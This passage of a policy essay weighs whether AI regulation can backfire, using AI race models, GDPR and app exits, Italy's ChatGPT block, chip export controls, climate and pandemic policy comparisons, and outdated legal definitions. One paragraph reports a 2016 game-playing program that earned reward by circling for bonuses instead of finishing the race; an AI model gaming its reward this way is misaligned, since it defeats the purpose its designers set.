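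Stafford and colleagues' charts start with one state a level ahead and show a similar pattern. At the lower level of enmity, both states use their most powerful version if its risk is under about 17%. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold back, and above about 20% the leader can too. Stafford and colleagues apply the idea to autonomous weapons. Major powers have refrained from fielding weapons with no human in control, for fear of killing civilians or starting a war by accident. A partial advance in safety might persuade governments that such weapons are good enough to use while serious dangers remain. They therefore suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until the results are enough to reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it.

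### A simpler race with a different result

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had earlier modelled a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses its safety level. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and the probability that it then causes a disaster depends only on its safety level.

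In this model, if nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and enmity is at its maximum, two teams produce a disaster half the time and five teams 80% of the time. These figures assume that dropping every precaution gives a team as big an advantage as the largest possible difference in capability. Halving the enmity between two teams eliminates the danger. More competitors usually make disaster more likely in the model, so if a costly rule drove small AI developers out of the race, the loss of competition might improve safety.

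The surprising result is that the risk rises from 50% to 67% when two bitterly opposed teams know each other's capabilities. A team that can see a rival close behind knows exactly how much caution would let the rival overtake it. Even disclosure duties that look safe might therefore increase the risk, since a public report on a new model's capabilities also lets competitors see how they compare. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because companies already learn a good deal from one another's products and a government could keep the most sensitive reports to itself.

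The two models also disagree about close races. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leader can be more careful the further ahead it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that the effect of a lead depends on the state that is behind. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the weaker state has little hope of winning, that state avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the weaker state is nearly as capable, it cuts corners on safety for a chance to win. The danger then falls if it catches up, because it can compete with a version of the technology it understands. The earlier model has no such option, since any extra care lowers a team's score.

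In both models, lower enmity never increases the danger. A policy that built trust between rivals would therefore be attractive under either set of assumptions, unlike a policy that changed how far apart they were.

### What a race model can't establish

The figures above depend heavily on some of the assumptions. In the example with milder rivals and a 22% risk, there is a second stable outcome in which both states use the powerful version because each expects the other to. Stafford and colleagues concentrate on the safest stable outcome, as a best case. If the rivals had settled into the second outcome instead, reducing the risk to 20% would have been a clear improvement.

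The states in the model also respond only to the current standings in the race, so they can't make a deal and punish whoever breaks it. Research advances at a fixed pace, regardless of spending. Stafford and colleagues relaxed some other assumptions, allowing for more than two racers and for a technology that never becomes perfectly safe, and got largely similar results. They caution against generalizing the findings too far, and say that reducing hostility may be a better policy than managing the gap between rivals.

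Neither model includes a legislature. A safety rule would change several things at once, including the pace of research and the cost of each option, and a regulator could forbid the powerful version outright. Most importantly, nobody knows whether the enmity between the United States and China should be set at 0.3 or 0.6. The models give strong reason to think a reversal is possible, and they show which facts it would depend on. They don't estimate how often reversals happen, which would require measuring the effects of real rules.

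### European privacy law and the missing apps

The EU adopted GDPR in April 2016 and began applying it on 25 May 2018. It required mobile app makers to protect personal data and get users' consent before processing it, which raised their costs and threatened their advertising income. Janßen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store each quarter from July 2016 to October 2019.

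The store held 2.8 million of these apps at the end of 2017 and almost a million fewer a year later. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when GDPR took effect. The number of new apps fell by 47.2%, adjusted for the researchers' tendency to discover new apps late.

To attribute this to GDPR, we would want to compare these apps with similar ones that the law didn't affect, but Janßen and colleagues admit that they could not find any. In the year after GDPR, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left the store. For developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the share was between 37.7% and 50%, depending on the country. We would expect such similar rates if GDPR affected developers everywhere, but also if it had little to do with the departures.

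Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued for the second explanation. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to meet a newer technical standard, and it then carried out the first large clear-out in its app store's ten-year history. The number of apps fell by 116,654 on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before GDPR applied. Apple's store was subject to the same law but had always removed outdated apps, and its number of apps held steady between the first and second quarters of 2018.

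Janßen and colleagues report that apps which asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location or contacts, were about twice as likely to leave Google's app store within a quarter as those that asked for none (29.7% against 15.6%). A serious objection to the figures on departures is that Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, which could have produced the same pattern.

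The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to something other than GDPR. The Oxford researchers suggest that Google's stricter reviews kept some apps out of its store, but the number of new apps on Apple's store had also halved by late 2018. A cause common to both stores is therefore more likely, and GDPR is an obvious candidate. Still, this evidence only compares the periods before and after GDPR, and anything else that made apps a worse business in 2018 could have produced the same fall.

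The apps that left accounted for only about 3.3% of use, so most people lost little. The loss of apps that were never launched may have mattered more, because developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed and the law therefore prevented some successes too. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the benefit consumers get from apps would eventually be 32% lower if success is completely unpredictable, and 17.5% lower if developers can predict it slightly.

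GDPR appears to have achieved some of what its makers wanted on privacy. About half of new apps asked for at least one sensitive permission before the law and about 44% did afterwards, although the share was already falling. GDPR therefore worked roughly as intended but had a harmful side effect, the size of which is disputed. Whether the privacy gain justified the harm depends on how much privacy is worth. Janßen and colleagues put the loss at $28.74 per user per year and the value of the added privacy at between $1.13 and $11.25, but they don't use these figures to judge the law. Their estimate of the loss rests on a price effect that they don't much trust, and their model leaves out privacy benefits that users don't notice.

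### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. The service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. Because the block was sudden and applied only in Italy, economists could compare people there with similar people elsewhere who were unaffected, a comparison that GDPR had not allowed.

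Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They measured the change in Italian users' activity between the four working days before the block and the first four working days after the following weekend. They then subtracted the change among users in Austria, France and Spain over the same days, to cancel out anything that affected all four countries, such as the approach of Easter.

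Overall, they found no significant effect on how much code Italians produced or how good it was, though Italians resolved fewer of the reported problems in their projects. Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time on wrong answers they couldn't recognise as wrong.

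*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version that the later paper replaced, reported a much more alarming result. In a sample of about 8,000, output fell by around half for two working days. That figure covered only releases, which are finished versions of software that programmers make available to others, and only users who listed an employer or other organisation. Releases are rare, and the same users' total activity showed no clear change. Someone who cited the 50% in the spring of 2023 as a measured harm of AI regulation would have been wrong about the typical programmer.

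By contrast, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied a longer period and found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4% and the learning of new programming languages by 8.4%. They used data on 88,022 GitHub users to compare Italy with France and Portugal over sixteen weeks, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it ended. In their data, having ChatGPT raised productivity most among less experienced programmers, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

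The different lengths of time studied may explain part of this. A beginner who gives up a distracting tool could do better for a week but worse over a month. The measures differ too. Kreitmeir and Raschky count anyone who opened an account in 2017 or later as less experienced, which would include people with six years of practice. Both studies cover only public projects, and they provide little evidence about a permanent ban, since people expected to get access back and still had other AI tools, including GitHub's own coding assistant.

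Some Italians got around the block on ChatGPT. In the days after it began, Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped, as did the use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is. These reactions weakened the block but did not reverse its effect, and it still got OpenAI to respond to the regulator within a month. The block probably also harmed programmers modestly, and more so as time went on.

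### American chips for China

The US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China most closely resemble the bold interventions at issue in AI policy, because training a leading model takes many of those chips. The United States tightened its existing controls in October 2022. Stafford and colleagues describe this as an effort to stop the Chinese military from using the chips to develop weapons. That year Congress also subsidised chip factories in the United States and barred companies that took the money from building new plants in China for the most advanced chips.

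Supporters of the controls argue that Chinese developers with fewer good chips will make slower progress in AI. Critics answer that the controls give China's chipmakers a captive market, and so speed up the independence that the United States wanted to prevent. Both could be right, since the controls could slow Chinese AI for some years but leave China with a stronger chip industry afterwards. That outcome would be a success to someone who expects the decisive years in AI to come soon, but might be a reversal to someone who expects the contest to last decades.

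The order of events supports the critics less than it may seem to. China was already spending heavily on making its own chips in 2020, and by the summer of 2022 a state-funded company was producing advanced ones. The October rules can't have caused either. They may have added to the effort, but measuring by how much would require knowing what China would have done without them. Researchers could compare Italy's programmers with those in Austria, France and Spain, but they have no country similar to China that could keep buying American chips. The evidence is therefore of a weaker kind than in the other two cases, and it doesn't justify classing the controls as a success, a partial failure or a reversal.

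Even if we knew that the controls had slowed China down, the race model suggests that we might still not know whether they had made the world safer. If the controls put China so far behind that it could not win the race even by cutting corners, it might stop trying, and the risk would fall. If they left it hostile, frustrated and still capable, it might deploy systems it did not understand, and the United States might hurry to finish first. Marsh had this kind of doubt about the same controls.

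### Which reactions people could have foreseen

Researchers who study regulation have a reason to look for surprising results, because a paper is less interesting if it finds that a rule worked as intended. A collection of their results will therefore make rules look more self-defeating than they are. The rules above did have some of their intended effects. Italy's regulator got its answer from OpenAI. European authorities had imposed 1,054 fines under GDPR, worth more than €1.6 billion, by April 2022. Studies cited by Janßen and colleagues found less outside code on websites after the law, although two of them found that the reduction did not last. Parson's example of car exhaust is an older success. Neither the GDPR studies nor the Italian ones found that a rule had defeated its own purpose.

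Many of the side effects were also predictable. Janßen and colleagues argue from the text of GDPR alone that it would raise developers' costs and reduce their income. When they surveyed 650 German developers in 2019, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The EU passed the law two years before applying it, so someone could have surveyed developers before it took effect. In Italy, guides to getting round the block appeared online at once, and researchers had already documented people getting round China's ban on Instagram.

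A side effect that a legislature can predict is a harm to weigh against the benefit, and doesn't make the direction of the overall effect unknown. Suppose a rule's direct benefit is worth 10 units. If small firms will leave the market, causing between 2 and 4 units of harm, the exact total is unknown but positive. If a foreign rival might speed up, causing between 2 and 30 units of harm, the total could be anywhere from +8 to −20, and informed people can reasonably disagree about whether to pass the rule. The first premise of the argument for caution depends on cases like the second.

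Nobody knew whether Italy's block on ChatGPT would help or hurt programmers. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote in April 2023 that the effect was unclear in advance, and two careful studies have since disagreed about how it affected beginners. But this was a side effect of a four-week measure, and no plausible answer would have made much difference to whether the block was a good idea.

The range of possible reactions from rival governments is much harder to estimate. App developers had little reason to mislead a survey about what a privacy law would cost them, and programmers leave a public record of their work every day. But a government that plans to race ahead while its rival pauses has a strong reason to say it will pause too, and a government that really would pause may struggle to convince others.

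## Whether climate and pandemic policy are easier to judge

Advocates of caution often say that governments face less of this uncertainty with climate change or infectious disease. Muehlhauser gave this claim some support when he remarked that agreement on strategy had been harder to reach in AI governance than in pandemic preparedness.

His remark is narrower than the claim. He was comparing discussions among people who shared his concern for the distant future, and he did not mention climate change. He was also talking about preparing for pandemics, and people who agree that a country should stockpile masks may still disagree bitterly about closing its schools. A better test is to ask how anyone could tell whether particular policies in each field help.

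### Four conditions

It is easiest to judge whether a policy helps or harms when four conditions hold:

1. People agree on a quantity that the policy should change, and somebody can measure it.
2. Researchers have tested the causal model that connects the policy to that quantity.
3. There have been repeated trials, or there are comparable cases with and without the policy.
4. Nobody is likely to react strongly enough to reverse the effect.

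A lower speed limit outside schools meets all four conditions. Everyone wants fewer injured children, and hospitals and police count them. Crash tests show that slower cars do less damage. Researchers can compare the thousands of streets that have such limits with the thousands that don't. Some drivers will take another route and endanger people there, but probably too few to make the town more dangerous overall.

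A policy can lack one of these if it is very strong on another. For example, after enough trials, we can know that a treatment works without knowing why. Trials also account for people's reactions, but only those that occur among the people studied and during the study period.

### Carbon prices

A carbon price makes companies or households pay for each tonne of greenhouse gas they release. A government can set the price directly as a tax, or it can cap total emissions and let companies trade a limited number of permits. Governments already count emissions, and the policy relies on a simple causal model in which people burn less fuel when it costs more. Economists have tested that model many times by studying how drivers and businesses respond to fuel prices.

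For *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024) screened 16,748 studies and kept 80 that compared emissions under a carbon price with an estimate of what they would have been without one. These studies covered 21 schemes. Under 17 of them, emissions fell by 5% to 21%, more than chance could easily explain. The average reduction across schemes was 10.4%.

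Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured striking results, so they recalculated the average using only the estimates with enough data to detect a realistic effect, about 30% of the total. The average fell to 6.8%, and the range fell to between 4% and 15%. They also judged that 46% of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias in their design, but leaving these out hardly changed the average. The least favourable estimates, for South Korea, Switzerland and Australia, came entirely from studies with a high risk of bias.

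Economists therefore have good evidence that a carbon price reduces emissions, but they disagree about how much. An earlier review had put the reduction at no more than 2%. The evidence also leaves out most schemes. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found studies of only 20 of the 73 schemes operating in 2023, and 35 of their 80 papers concerned pilot schemes in China. Of the 38 schemes introduced by 2015, 18 had no study. If researchers preferred to study schemes that seemed to be working, the average would overstate the reduction.

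A factory can respond to a carbon price by moving abroad, as the AI laboratories did in the earlier example. Suppose a steelworks emitting 100 tonnes closes, and a foreign rival emits an extra 60 tonnes to make the same steel. The country's emissions fall by 100 tonnes, but the world's fall by only 40. If the foreign plant emitted more than an extra 100 tonnes, the carbon price would raise world emissions. This could happen in a particular industry, but it is unlikely for a whole scheme that also covers heating and transport, because people can't move their homes and daily journeys abroad to avoid it.

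### The search for large falls in emissions

The evidence is thinner for most other climate policies. Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, studied about 1,500 occasions between 1998 and 2022 when one of 41 countries adopted or tightened a climate policy. For each country, they used machine learning to search emissions from buildings, electricity, industry and transport for sudden falls that a comparison group of countries did not share, allowing for economic growth, population and the weather. They then checked which policies the government had adopted or tightened around the time of each fall.

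They found 69 large falls, averaging 19.4%, and could match 63 of them to at least one policy. The method could detect only falls above a minimum size, which ranged from 4.5% to 13%, so the more than 1,400 policies that weren't matched to a fall didn't necessarily fail. It could easily have missed the effect of British Columbia's carbon tax, which reduced emissions by 5.4% according to Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues. The search also targeted falls, so it can't show how many policies increased emissions.

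The 63 matches are weaker evidence than they may appear. If 1,500 policies were spread evenly over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, each sector of each country would get a new or tighter policy every two or three years. A search around the date of any fall would often find one by chance. Where the policies did cause the fall, it may be unclear which of them mattered, since 70% of the matched falls had two or more. For example, emissions from British power stations fell sharply in 2015 and 2016. The government had introduced a minimum carbon price in 2013, but it had also tightened air pollution standards, supported renewable energy and announced that it would phase out coal plants. Stechemesser and colleagues acknowledge that one policy in such a mix may cause most of the fall, and that another may even make the mix less effective.

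Taxation was the only instrument that did about as well alone as in combination in every sector, which fits the evidence on carbon prices. In the buildings sector, bans and phase-outs were associated with average emissions falls of about 13% alone and 32% in a mix. Stechemesser and colleagues found no large fall from pricing in the electricity sector of developing economies, perhaps because power companies there often do not operate in free markets. Researchers therefore have good evidence that a few climate policies cut emissions, but for hundreds of others that effect is only plausible.

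### Steroids for Covid-19

In the spring of 2020, doctors did not know whether steroids would help or harm patients in hospital with Covid-19. Steroids reduce inflammation, which was damaging patients' lungs, but they can also weaken the body's defences against a virus. Many guidelines advised against them, while Chinese guidelines recommended them for severe cases. As many as half the patients in some groups received them.

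Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) reported the trial that settled much of this argument. At 176 organisations in Britain's National Health Service, they randomly assigned 2,104 patients to receive dexamethasone, a common steroid, and 4,321 to receive only the usual care. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the dexamethasone group and 25.7% of the usual-care group had died. The effect depended on how ill patients were when they joined the trial.

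| Breathing support at the start | Died with dexamethasone | Died with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |

The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance, so the trial does not show that the drug harmed the least ill patients. But it gave doctors no reason to prescribe the drug to those patients, and good reason to prescribe it to patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator.

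The trial recruited all these patients between 19 March and 8 June 2020. Experts had disagreed beforehand about whether the treatment would help or harm, much as Muehlhauser's colleagues disagreed about AI regulation. They could resolve the question quickly, without first settling the theoretical argument about steroids, because hospitals had thousands of similar patients, each of whom would recover or die within weeks.

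### School closures

Governments could not randomly assign countries to close their schools. According to *Effectiveness of social distancing measures and lockdowns for reducing transmission of COVID-19*, many governments closed schools in early 2020 because children play an important part in spreading influenza. Governments had little direct evidence then about how much children spread the new virus.

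*Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics* (Ragonnet, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) fitted a mathematical model to the deaths recorded in each of 74 countries from 2020 to 2022, then reran it as if schools had stayed open. By its central estimates, the closures reduced deaths in 65 countries, with the largest reduction, 73%, in Thailand, and increased them in nine, including by 7% in the United Kingdom.

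A closure could increase deaths by delaying infections. Fewer people caught the early form of the virus and became immune, so more of the epidemic happened while the Delta variant was spreading. The people who caught the virus were also older on average, so they were more likely to die.

These estimates are so uncertain that Ragonnet and colleagues could be reasonably confident for only 20 of the 74 countries that closures had reduced deaths. Longer closures did not clearly save more lives. Japan reduced deaths by an estimated 26% with five weeks of closures, while the Philippines, which closed its schools for more than 70 weeks, reduced them by an estimated 14%. The main version of the model assumes that closing schools changed contacts only at school. The conclusions for each country held up when the researchers assumed that people also had more contact at home, but no model can show directly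 what would have happened with the schools open.

In *Optimal pandemic control strategies and cost-effectiveness of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions*, Irons and Raftery (2025) reached a firmer conclusion about the United States in 2020. They estimated that closures, distancing, masks and similar measures together prevented about 860,000 deaths that year. School closures helped slow the virus, but children learned less as a result, which will cost the country at least $2 trillion in future output. They calculated that a better combination of the other measures, with schools open, would have reduced the total cost of the pandemic from $4.6 trillion to $1.9 trillion and probably saved more than 100,000 additional lives.

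*Policy insights for national school meals programmes* (2025) reports generally low confidence in the evidence that school closures had a meaningful effect on transmission. It also reports a 9% reduction in learning on standardised tests.

Some of this disagreement arises because the studies cover different periods. Irons and Raftery's analysis ends in December 2020, so it leaves out the delayed deaths that Ragonnet and colleagues attribute to the Delta variant. Some also arises because people wanted to protect different things. A government that counted only deaths in the first year could reach a different answer from one that also counted children's education, even if both accepted every estimate.

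### Biofuels

The US Renewable Fuel Standard requires fuel companies to use minimum amounts of biofuel, much of which is ethanol made from maize. Maize absorbs carbon dioxide as it grows, so burning ethanol in place of petrol seems likely to reduce emissions. But the mandate also increases demand for maize. If farmers respond by clearing grassland or forest, the soil and plants release carbon. The clearing may happen in another country, where farmers plant more because crop prices have risen. This effect is called indirect land-use change.

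Ordinary renewable fuel must produce at least 20% less greenhouse gas over its life cycle than petroleum fuel did in 2005, according to Resources for the Future's *Indirect Land-Use Change*. In an invented example, petrol produces 100 units of emissions and ethanol produces 65, excluding land clearing. If land clearing adds 10 units, ethanol produces 75 and meets the target. If it adds 20, ethanol produces 85 and misses the target, but is still better than petrol. If it adds 50, ethanol produces 115 and the mandate makes climate change worse. Nobody can directly observe how much land clearing the mandate causes, because a farmer who clears a field in another country does not know how much American ethanol affected the price of maize.

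*Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (2022) concludes from the programme's history that American maize ethanol missed the mandate's own emissions target, even without counting the likely effects on land abroad. It also concludes that producing the ethanol harmed water quality and reduced the area of land set aside for conservation. Critics disputed its estimate of land-use change within the United States, and Lark, Hendricks and colleagues defended the estimate in *Reply to Falconi et al* (2022). In *RFA to CARB* (2025), the Renewable Fuels Association, an ethanol industry group, calls the decade-old land-use estimate that California applies to maize ethanol "obsolete".

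Congress created the biofuel mandate in 2005. Resources for the Future's *The Future of Biofuels*, which draws on discussions from twenty years later, still describes a debate about how such policies affect emissions. This is a problem for the third premise of the argument for caution, that we will know more later. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers indirect land-use change mainly when it approves a fuel, and it has not routinely updated its estimates for fuels already approved.

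The programme has kept growing despite the disagreement. Farm Policy News' *EPA sets record high biofuel blending volumes* (2026) reports that the agency's latest targets would require the production and use of biodiesel and renewable diesel to rise by more than 60% from 2025. The agriculture secretary expected the targets to add $3–4 billion to farm income. People who value the mandate mainly for that income can consider it a success whatever its effect on the climate.

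### Solar geoengineering and dangerous pathogens

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Scientists understand the basic mechanism and saw something similar in 1991, when Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines and put enough sulphur dioxide into the atmosphere to cool the world by about half a degree for a year or two.

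The overall effect of a geoengineering programme is still very hard to judge. It could relieve heat in one country but change rainfall and cause drought in another, and governments have not agreed on how to weigh those outcomes. They might also cut emissions less because the immediate danger had eased. If the spraying then stopped suddenly, much of the postponed warming would arrive within a few years. Scientists can learn little about these consequences from an eruption that lasts for days, and they cannot fully test a programme lasting decades without carrying it out on the Earth itself.

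Pandemic policy has a similar case. In 2011, scientists in the Netherlands and the United States announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Defenders argue that such experiments reveal which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory, or that someone could use the published methods to make a weapon.

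The US government stopped funding some of this research in October 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017. Three years without a disaster could not show whether the pause had helped, because laboratory accidents that start a pandemic would be rare even without a pause. If the research would have helped to prevent a natural pandemic, nobody would know which one. Work could also continue in other countries, perhaps in less secure laboratories. Judging a pause in AI development involves much the same difficulties.

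### A clear case and an unclear one in AI

The same conditions also make some AI policies easier to judge than others. "Nudification" apps use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude image. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that an EU ban on them had begun to apply. An amendment to the AI Act, in force since July, introduced the ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

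Nearly everyone agrees that there should be fewer such images. Police, schools and helplines can count complaints about them, although many victims will not complain. The ban relies on the simple causal claim that a teenager who can't find an app that undresses classmates is less likely to make the image. Researchers have not had time to measure the ban's effect, but they will be able to compare complaints before and after it, and between countries with and without one.

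Some users will evade the ban, perhaps with a VPN, as Italians did when their regulator blocked ChatGPT, or by running an image model on their own computer. This would reduce the ban's benefit, but would reverse it only if the ban led people to make more of these images, which is hard to imagine. The ban might also make companies block some harmless photo editing, but that is a small loss compared with the harm to victims. We can therefore be fairly confident that the ban helps, though we don't know how much.

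The ban is also a bold intervention, because it prohibits companies by law from offering AI for one purpose. It shows that bold rules are not always hard to judge. This does not refute the first premise of the argument for caution, which is only that the effects of *many* bold interventions are unclear.

Slowing the development of frontier models does badly on all four conditions. Its supporters want to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure directly, while its opponents also want to count the delay to cures and economic growth. If governments imposed a slowdown and five years passed without a catastrophe, people could still disagree about whether the slowdown had worked or there had never been any danger. Nobody has tested whether companies would use the extra time to make their systems safer. There is only one frontier to slow down, and rivals abroad might speed up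 in response, as they can in the race models.

Other AI rules fall between these extremes. If a law requires companies to report serious incidents, a regulator can soon see whether reports arrive, but it will take longer to learn whether the reports prevent accidents. With export controls, officials can count chips, but they can't observe how China would have developed AI without the controls.

The table gives a rough judgement of each policy. The entries for dexamethasone describe what doctors knew after the trial.

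| Policy | Agreed quantity | Tested causal model | Trials or comparable cases | Reactions could reverse the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price | Yes | Yes | Many | Unlikely |
| Ethanol mandate | Partly | Disputed | Few | Yes |
| Solar geoengineering | No | For cooling only | Volcanoes only | Yes |
| Dexamethasone for severe Covid-19 | Yes | Partly | Large trial | Unlikely |
| School closures | No | Partly | Many, but hard to compare | In some countries |
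| Pause in pathogen research | No | No | Very few | Yes |
| Nudification ban | Yes | Simple but new | Possible soon | Unlikely |
| Slowing frontier AI | No | No | None | Yes |

### Feedback and surprise in all three fields

Researchers who study complex systems have a more general objection to the comparison. Kolt and colleagues group AI with public health and the climate, and describe several features that make such systems hard to predict. One is feedback, in which an effect becomes a cause. For example, an algorithm that predicts house prices can influence what buyers offer, and the new prices then influence its next predictions. Another is a cascade, in which a failure spreads between connected systems. A power cut can disable internet services, which can cause further power cuts.

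Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, applies this thinking to regulation itself, arguing that companies study a rule and adapt to it. If a law places heavier duties on "high-risk" AI systems, a company may split a product into parts that each fall below the high-risk threshold, or pass the risk on to its customers. Measured compliance can then improve while the harm moves somewhere regulators don't monitor. Paz wants governments to simulate a rule before they adopt it, then watch its effects and revise it.

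His argument is conceptual, and he doesn't measure how often harm moves in this way. Some policies in complex systems do have predictable effects. A national economy is full of feedback and adaptation, yet carbon prices have reduced emissions in places as different as Sweden and China. An economist may be able to predict the average response of thousands of factories to a tax without knowing how any particular factory will respond. School closures are a better example for Paz, since in some countries the effect on immunity seems to have outweighed the immediate protection.

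Kolt and colleagues prefer early action partly because, they argue, the harm from delay can multiply while the burden of acting early grows steadily. If infections double every week, a government that waits four weeks faces sixteen times as many infections, whereas one that starts four weeks earlier adds four weeks of restrictions. Kolt and colleagues would therefore let regulators act on incomplete evidence about AI, such as interim test results suggesting that a model has dangerous capabilities, when a failure could spread quickly through connected systems.

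This arithmetic holds only if the government's measure slows the spread. If the measure speeds it up, acting early multiplies the harm. It is reasonable to assume a slowdown in Kolt and colleagues' example of requiring extra safeguards after a worrying test, but experts disagree about whether a law that slows one country's laboratories while others carry on would have that effect.

### What remains of the comparison

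Someone who is cautious about AI policy because its effects are hard to predict could still have supported the first carbon taxes. Finland adopted one in 1990 and Sweden followed in 1991, before anyone could evaluate such a tax. But both governments had good reason to expect that people would burn less fuel if it cost more, and a parliament that regretted the tax could repeal it, as Australia's did after two years. Much of the evidence that Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues later collected exists only because governments went ahead without it.

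The comparison also holds for dexamethasone, since the cautious choice in March 2020 was to run a trial, and doctors ran one. It works less well for school closures. Governments had to decide within days, with poor evidence, and keeping schools open was also a choice that could lead to deaths. Someone who recommends waiting on AI because its effects are unclear therefore can't cite school closures as evidence that pandemic policy is much easier to judge.

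How easily governments can judge a policy depends more on the kind of harm it addresses than on whether it concerns climate, pandemics or AI. Countries release greenhouse gases every year and hospitals treat new patients every day, so a government can see a policy's results and adjust it. AI also causes harms that recur often enough to count, including fake nude images, fraud and discrimination by automated systems. Governments can learn how well rules against these harms work, much as they did with carbon prices.

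The catastrophes that worry people most about frontier AI would happen once, if at all, like a failed geoengineering programme or an escaped virus. Policies meant to prevent them are similarly hard to judge, so a government that adopted only AI rules whose effects it could judge with confidence would mostly address less serious harms. Whether it should wait or risk adopting rules with less certain effects depends partly on how easily it could correct a mistaken rule.

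## How legal definitions of AI go out of date

A sound law can become a mistake if its wording stays fixed while the technology changes. The risk is greatest when the wording relies on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the legislature cares about. AI laws rely heavily on proxies because nobody can directly measure how dangerous a model is.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains why lawmakers use proxies anyway. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a proxy for safe driving. Some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 40, but the limit is much easier to follow and enforce than an order to "drive safely". A rule is *misspecified* when its proxy no longer serves the rule's purpose.

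The term comes from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points, assuming it would earn them by finishing quickly. The program scored more by driving in circles to collect the same bonuses repeatedly, though it crashed into other boats and occasionally caught fire.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. If the rule's only purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, it is *over-inclusive*, because it also keeps out electric cars. It is also *under-inclusive*, because it lets a food stall run a diesel generator. New inventions make the rule harder to apply, because someone who wrote it before drones existed never considered whether a drone is a vehicle.

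### The Audio Home Recording Act

American record companies argued for years that copying music at home was illegal, while makers of recording equipment defended the practice. Congress tried to settle the dispute with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Under the Act, people could make as many copies as they liked, but the price of digital recording equipment would include a royalty. Congress also wanted the equipment to prevent digital copies of digital copies.

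Legislators expected digital audio tape recorders to become ordinary household appliances, so they wrote detailed rules for "digital audio recording devices". To count as one, a machine had to be able to copy a "digital musical recording". That term excluded any recording stored on an object, such as a computer's hard drive, that also held computer programs.

Digital tape never caught on in American homes. Instead, people kept music on their computers and copied it to early MP3 players such as the Rio. The recording industry's trade association sued the Rio's manufacturer for ignoring the Act. A federal appeals court ruled that the Act did not apply, because the Rio copied songs only from hard drives. The judges recognised that their decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any manufacturer could now avoid it by passing music through a computer, but they would not override its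 plain wording. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* calculates that the Act was obsolete less than six years after Congress passed it.

Winter and Bullock cite the Act as a warning against regulating ahead of a technology, and think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet has held up better. The example gives only limited support to the argument for caution, because the Act failed by doing too little, leaving the makers of MP3 players about where they would have been without it. A definition covering every computer could have done more damage by adding a music royalty to the price of machines bought for work.

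### Nuclear weapons that never completed an orbit

In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to "place in orbit around the Earth" any object carrying nuclear weapons. It soon became clear that the Soviet Union was planning missiles that would enter an orbital path but drop onto their targets before circling the Earth. As *The Governance Misspecification Problem* explains, being "in orbit" requires at least one full circuit, so these missiles complied with the treaty. They could also evade the American early-warning system, which might have given the Soviet Union an advantage in a first strike.

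The United States eventually extended its warning system to detect and track the missiles. In 1979, twelve years after the treaty, the Soviet Union agreed to a ban that named "fractional orbital missiles".

Congress had chosen the wrong product, whereas the treaty's negotiators had left a gap that a rival was willing to exploit. Companies look for such gaps too. When the United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the chipmaker Nvidia modified two of its chips to stay within the limits and sold them there. A year later, the Commerce Department banned those as well, and waived the usual 30-day wait before a new rule takes effect. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a cut-off, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The department had the power to change its own rule and closed the gap in a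 year, while the two superpowers had needed twelve years to close theirs.

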